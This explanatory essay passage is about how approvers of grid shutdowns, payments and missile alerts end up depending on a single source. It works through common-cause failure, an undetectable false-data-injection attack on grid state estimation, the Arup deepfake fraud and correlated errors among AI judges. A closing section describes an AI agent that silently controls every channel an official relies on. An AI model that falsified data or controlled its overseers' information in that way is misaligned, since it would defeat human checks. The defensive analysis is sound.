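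Sealing a record takes much less work than reading one, so an organisation can seal them all and examine a few thoroughly. A grid company that approves 200 shutdowns a year could have an outside engineer review ten of them, chosen at random, within a week of each decision. The engineer would need access to the company's other sensors and the right to interview the contractor, because with only the official's screen and a valid hash, she would probably approve the shutdown too.

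## What protects an approver from depending on one source?

Companies often respond to a bad approval by requiring another signature. A second signer may notice a mistake that is visible in the request, such as a wrong date. But an outside engineer who sees only the official's screen relies on the same source as the official. If that screen falsely shows line 4 at 104 °C, neither of them can learn from it that the line is at 65 °C.

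### Why extra approvers stop helping

Suppose three officials must all approve a shutdown, and a false request deceives each of them 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, meaning that one official's mistake doesn't make the others' more likely, all three will approve one in a million false requests (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to calculate its effect, called the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failure, Q, into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a part βQ in which the whole group fails together. If a tenth of the officials' failures have a common cause, β is 0.1, and the chance that all three fail is

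0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand. The table gives the number of false requests, out of a million, that every approver would accept.

| Approvers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Because of the shared failures, at least 1,000 would be accepted however many people sign. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the total far more than adding a fourth official, because three approvers would then accept only about 101.

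The NRC uses a more detailed model for its own work because this one ignores cases in which some but not all components fail together. It lists similar design, maintenance, operating practices and surroundings among the causes of joint failure. Approvers may share a briefing, a training course or a manager. Bybit's three signers relied on the same tampered web page, so their three signatures gave little more protection than one. Even full independence helps little if each person reads carelessly. Testers in the Claude Code study approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, so two independent testers would both have approved about 75%.

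People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of a million tests. But several programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to go wrong in the same places.

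Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, so imperfect independence is much better than none. But these programs all received correct radar data. If someone had falsified the data, even three perfect programs would have given the same wrong answer.

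### Readings that agree and are all false

A grid company can test its data by checking whether the readings are consistent with each other. For instance, the power leaving a substation should equal the sum of the power on its lines. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) shows how an attacker can inject false readings that pass such a test.

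A control centre estimates the state of the grid from its meters, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid. H is a table of known numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown, and Hx is what the meters would read in state x if they were perfect. e is the list of the meters' small random errors. A company normally has more meters than unknowns, and the spare readings make the test possible.

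The computer looks for the estimate, x̂, whose predicted readings Hx̂ fit the actual readings best:

x̂ = (H<sup>T</sup>WH)<sup>−1</sup>H<sup>T</sup>Wz

W is a table of weights that gives accurate meters more influence, the raised T means swapping rows and columns, and the raised −1 means taking the inverse. The computer then calculates the remaining disagreement, ‖z − Hx̂‖, by squaring each meter's difference, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the result is above a threshold, τ, the computer raises an alarm.

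Now suppose an attacker picks any change, c, that she wants to make to the estimate, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(H<sup>T</sup>WH)<sup>−1</sup>H<sup>T</sup>W(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the inverse cancels H<sup>T</sup>WH and leaves c. The new disagreement is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The attacker has changed the readings exactly as a real change of c in the grid would have changed them, so they fit together just as well as the true ones did.

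For example, suppose a substation supplies only lines 4 and 5, and the unknowns are the megawatts on each. (Liu and colleagues use voltage angles as the unknowns, but the algebra is the same.) One meter measures line 4, another line 5, and a third the total, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters are equally accurate, and the alarm threshold is 5.

| Readings | Line 4 meter | Line 5 meter | Total meter | Estimate for lines 4 and 5 | Disagreement |
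|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 90 | 153 | 61 and 91 | 1.7 |
| Only the line 5 meter altered | 60 | 60 | 153 | 71 and 71 | 19.1 |
| Line 5 and total meters altered | 60 | 60 | 123 | 61 and 61 | 1.7 |

The attacker wants line 5 to look able to take over the load from line 4. If she lowers only the line 5 reading by 30, the alarm goes off. If she also lowers the total by 30, c is (0, −30) and a is (0, −30, −30). The estimate for line 5 then falls from 91 to 61, and no alarm sounds.

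Protecting some of the meters can stop her, because she has to leave their readings unchanged. If the company protects only the total, she can still add 30 to line 4 and subtract 30 from line 5. If it also protects the meter on line 4, she cannot change the estimate for line 4, and the fixed total then prevents her from changing line 5, so c must be zero.

In general, the company must protect n meters whose rows in H are independent, meaning that no reading can be calculated from the others. Two protected meters on line 4 would not be enough, because they would give no information about line 5. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) cites a proof that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to rule out the undetectable attack. On a large grid, this can mean protecting several hundred meters, which is expensive.

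The attack is demanding because the attacker has to know H, which changes whenever equipment goes out of service, and has to reach meters that are often behind fences. Liu and colleagues also used a simplified model of power flow that becomes less accurate on large grids, and they acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something odd. But in their simulations of a network with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was usually enough to insert a chosen error into one quantity. Protection also doesn't prevent small falsehoods that stay within the error the test tolerates.

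The number of sources an approver has matters less than who can alter them and what they measure. A few sources that cover every fact the decision depends on, and that the information supplier cannot alter, protect the approver better than many that the supplier can alter together. At Natanz, Stuxnet affected both the screens and the automatic alarms by falsifying the memory they relied on.

### The Arup fraud

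Fraudsters can make messages agree in the same way. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, seemingly from head office, about a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing, according to HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), but put his doubts aside after joining a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024).

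The police believed the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the chief financial officer's voice. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, says that there was so no real interaction. The fake chief financial officer gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message. The Standard reports that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

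The employee therefore received consistent information through several channels, but the fraudsters controlled all of them. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that nobody had broken into the company's systems. The fraud was falsification, since the employee knew he was transferring money but was wrong about who had asked for it.

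An approver can protect herself by starting the second conversation instead of accepting one that the supplier offers. The employee could have phoned the finance chief on a number from the company directory. The Hong Kong police recommend such a call, and suggest asking the person on the screen to turn their head or testing them with questions. Any unexpected question would probably have exposed a recording. Greig made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes using free software. It wasn't very convincing, but tests of the image will become less useful as fakes improve, while a call to a known number works however good the fake is.

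A phone call to verify a request fails if the approver takes the number from the request, or if the person who answers has been fooled too. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each of her transfers, and she confirmed them because she still believed the fraudster. The check also depends on the approver having doubts, so a company should require the call for every large payment.

### How missile warning uses different sensors

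The United States designed its missile-warning system around sensors that are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate's armed services committee, explains that satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then look for the missile itself. Another heat source might register as a launch on a satellite, but it would not appear on radar as a missile heading for North America. Military planners call this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

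At 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from the defence secretary to the president. The command phoned NORAD, the joint American and Canadian centre that analysed the warning data, and NORAD had no sign of an attack. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines.

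The command also received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine missiles, and neither showed anything. The false figures fit no plausible pattern of attack and differed between command posts. Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Investigators later traced it to a faulty chip that was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in the equipment that relayed NORAD's messages. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data took another route.

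The separate route mattered more in this false alarm than the use of two kinds of sensor, which is often credited with the success. No sensor had given a false reading. If the satellite and radar data had reached the bomber command only through NORAD's relay, the broken chip could have produced a false report from both. An approver therefore needs sources that measure different things and reach her by different paths. The 1980 system only partly met this standard, because the radars that watched for land-based missiles sent their data to NORAD alone.

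The president did not have to decide anything that night, so the incident tested the people who would have briefed him, not the approver. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff, who handled the false data well, could have recognised a real attack that began during the incident.

Short warning times make this design harder to maintain. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take less. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found in an instruction from 2011 that American commanders had chosen to receive warnings of short-range missiles sooner and accept more false ones. The Jamestown Foundation argues that China's efforts to react faster and merge data from several sensors are weakening the requirement for two separate confirmations. Merged data can be more accurate, but an officer who sees only the combined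 result can't tell an error in the merging software from agreement between the sensors.

### Delay and reversible first steps

Starting the engines was a reversible first step that made the bombers more likely to survive a real attack. The crews shut the engines down again, and no bomber took off. After the false alarms, the command changed its rules so that the duty officer would usually compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

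Even reversible steps can set off further steps. The officers had called a formal conference mainly to end the incident, but the procedure included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. An enemy who saw these preparations might have mistaken them for the start of an attack.

The grid official could order a lower load on line 4 before agreeing to disconnect it. If the line is overheating, this gives some protection immediately and allows time to send someone with a thermal camera. A payment is harder to reverse, but a company can start with a small one. Arup's employee made 15 transfers over about a week, averaging HK$13 million each. A rule that someone must phone the finance chief after the first transfer could have prevented most of the loss.

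A delay helps only if someone uses it to consult a source that the supplier doesn't control. Otherwise, the official will just reread the same false request. A dishonest supplier can also claim that there is no time to wait, and sometimes that is true. In an emergency, the best protection is one that the organisation has built beforehand. The officer at the bomber command could look at the direct sensor data in seconds, whereas convening a review would have taken hours.

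### An opponent with access to the full file

When there is more time, an organisation can appoint someone to argue against the request. This is most useful against selected information, because an opponent has a reason to look for what the supplier left out.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. Judges answered questions about long stories they had not read. In one version, a single expert who had the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In another, two experts who had the story argued for opposing answers. The experts could quote from the story to support their case. The judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two. Adding the second expert was useful, but the judges were still wrong about one time in six, and both experts had access to a true and complete text.

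The opponent also needs to see the whole file, which the lawyers who challenge the FBI's surveillance applications may not get. In the line 4 case, an opponent with only the two-page request could question whether 104 °C was dangerous, but would need the sensor records to point out that the line had cooled and that line 5 was almost full.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who truly disagreed with a group stimulated better thinking than one who was playing devil's advocate. An organisation might therefore choose an opponent who would bear the consequences of a needless shutdown, such as the manager of the hospital at the end of line 5. Nobody seems to have tested this for approvals like the grid official's. Opposition also offers little protection against falsified sensor records, because both sides will rely on the same false reading of 104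 °C.

### Deciding again with more information

To find out how often its approvers are misled, an organisation can ask a second panel to decide a sample of old cases again. The panel gets the original request, the material that the supplier left out and any independent measurements. It must not know what happened afterwards, because a bad outcome such as a blackout would make the original decision look worse than it was.

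Some reviewers would disagree even if they had the same information. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees assess the same 166 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). An audit therefore needs a comparison panel that sees only what the original approver saw, to measure how much disagreement occurs without any difference in information.

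Suppose the grid company has both panels decide 100 approved shutdowns again. The comparison panel rejects 12 of them, and the panel with the fuller file rejects 30. The difference of 18 is an estimate of how many approvals depended on what the requests left out. If one contractor accounts for most of that difference, the company can investigate that contractor first. If the comparison panel had rejected 28, the company's main problem would be unclear standards.

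Such an audit measures how the selection of information affects decisions, which an input record alone cannot do. But it comes too late to help in the cases it examines, and it needs many similar decisions. A country that might approve a nuclear launch once in a century could audit only repeated exercises. The audit also cannot detect a false reading if the fuller file comes from the same sensors.

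### When one AI system supplies every channel

Suppose the grid company's AI agent writes the request for a shutdown. The official has a doubt and types a question, which the agent answers. An engineer writes a second opinion, using the agent's summary of the sensor data. The company appoints someone to argue against the shutdown, who asks the agent to find weaknesses in the case. The official appears to have four sources, but a single error by the agent could make all of them wrong.

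Using a different AI model for each task helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten AI judges from five small models by giving each model two different styles of prompt. The judges decided which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared their mistakes. They summarised the result with the formula

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

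Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), and n<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, n<sub>eff</sub> is about 3.5.

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Models from different companies were about as closely correlated as models from the same company. Adding weaker models to the leading ones provided more independent information. On one set of questions, though, the three leading models had the most accurate majority vote, so a company should not choose a reviewer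 only because it differs from the others.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

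These studies measured mistakes on questions with known answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. A hidden instruction that fools one model might not fool another. Still, the results make it unsafe to treat agreement between AI reviewers as confirmation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a partial test, in which each reviewer assesses a claim and its opposite. A reviewer that accepts both "line 4 is above its limit" and "line 4 is not above its limit" must be wrong about one of them. This exposes inconsistency, but a reviewer given a false reading of 104 °C can assess both claims consistently and still be wrong.

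The official needs at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a gauge wired to its own display or a phone call to an engineer standing near the line. The company should also check what that engineer relies on, since he may be reading the temperature from a tablet that the agent updates.
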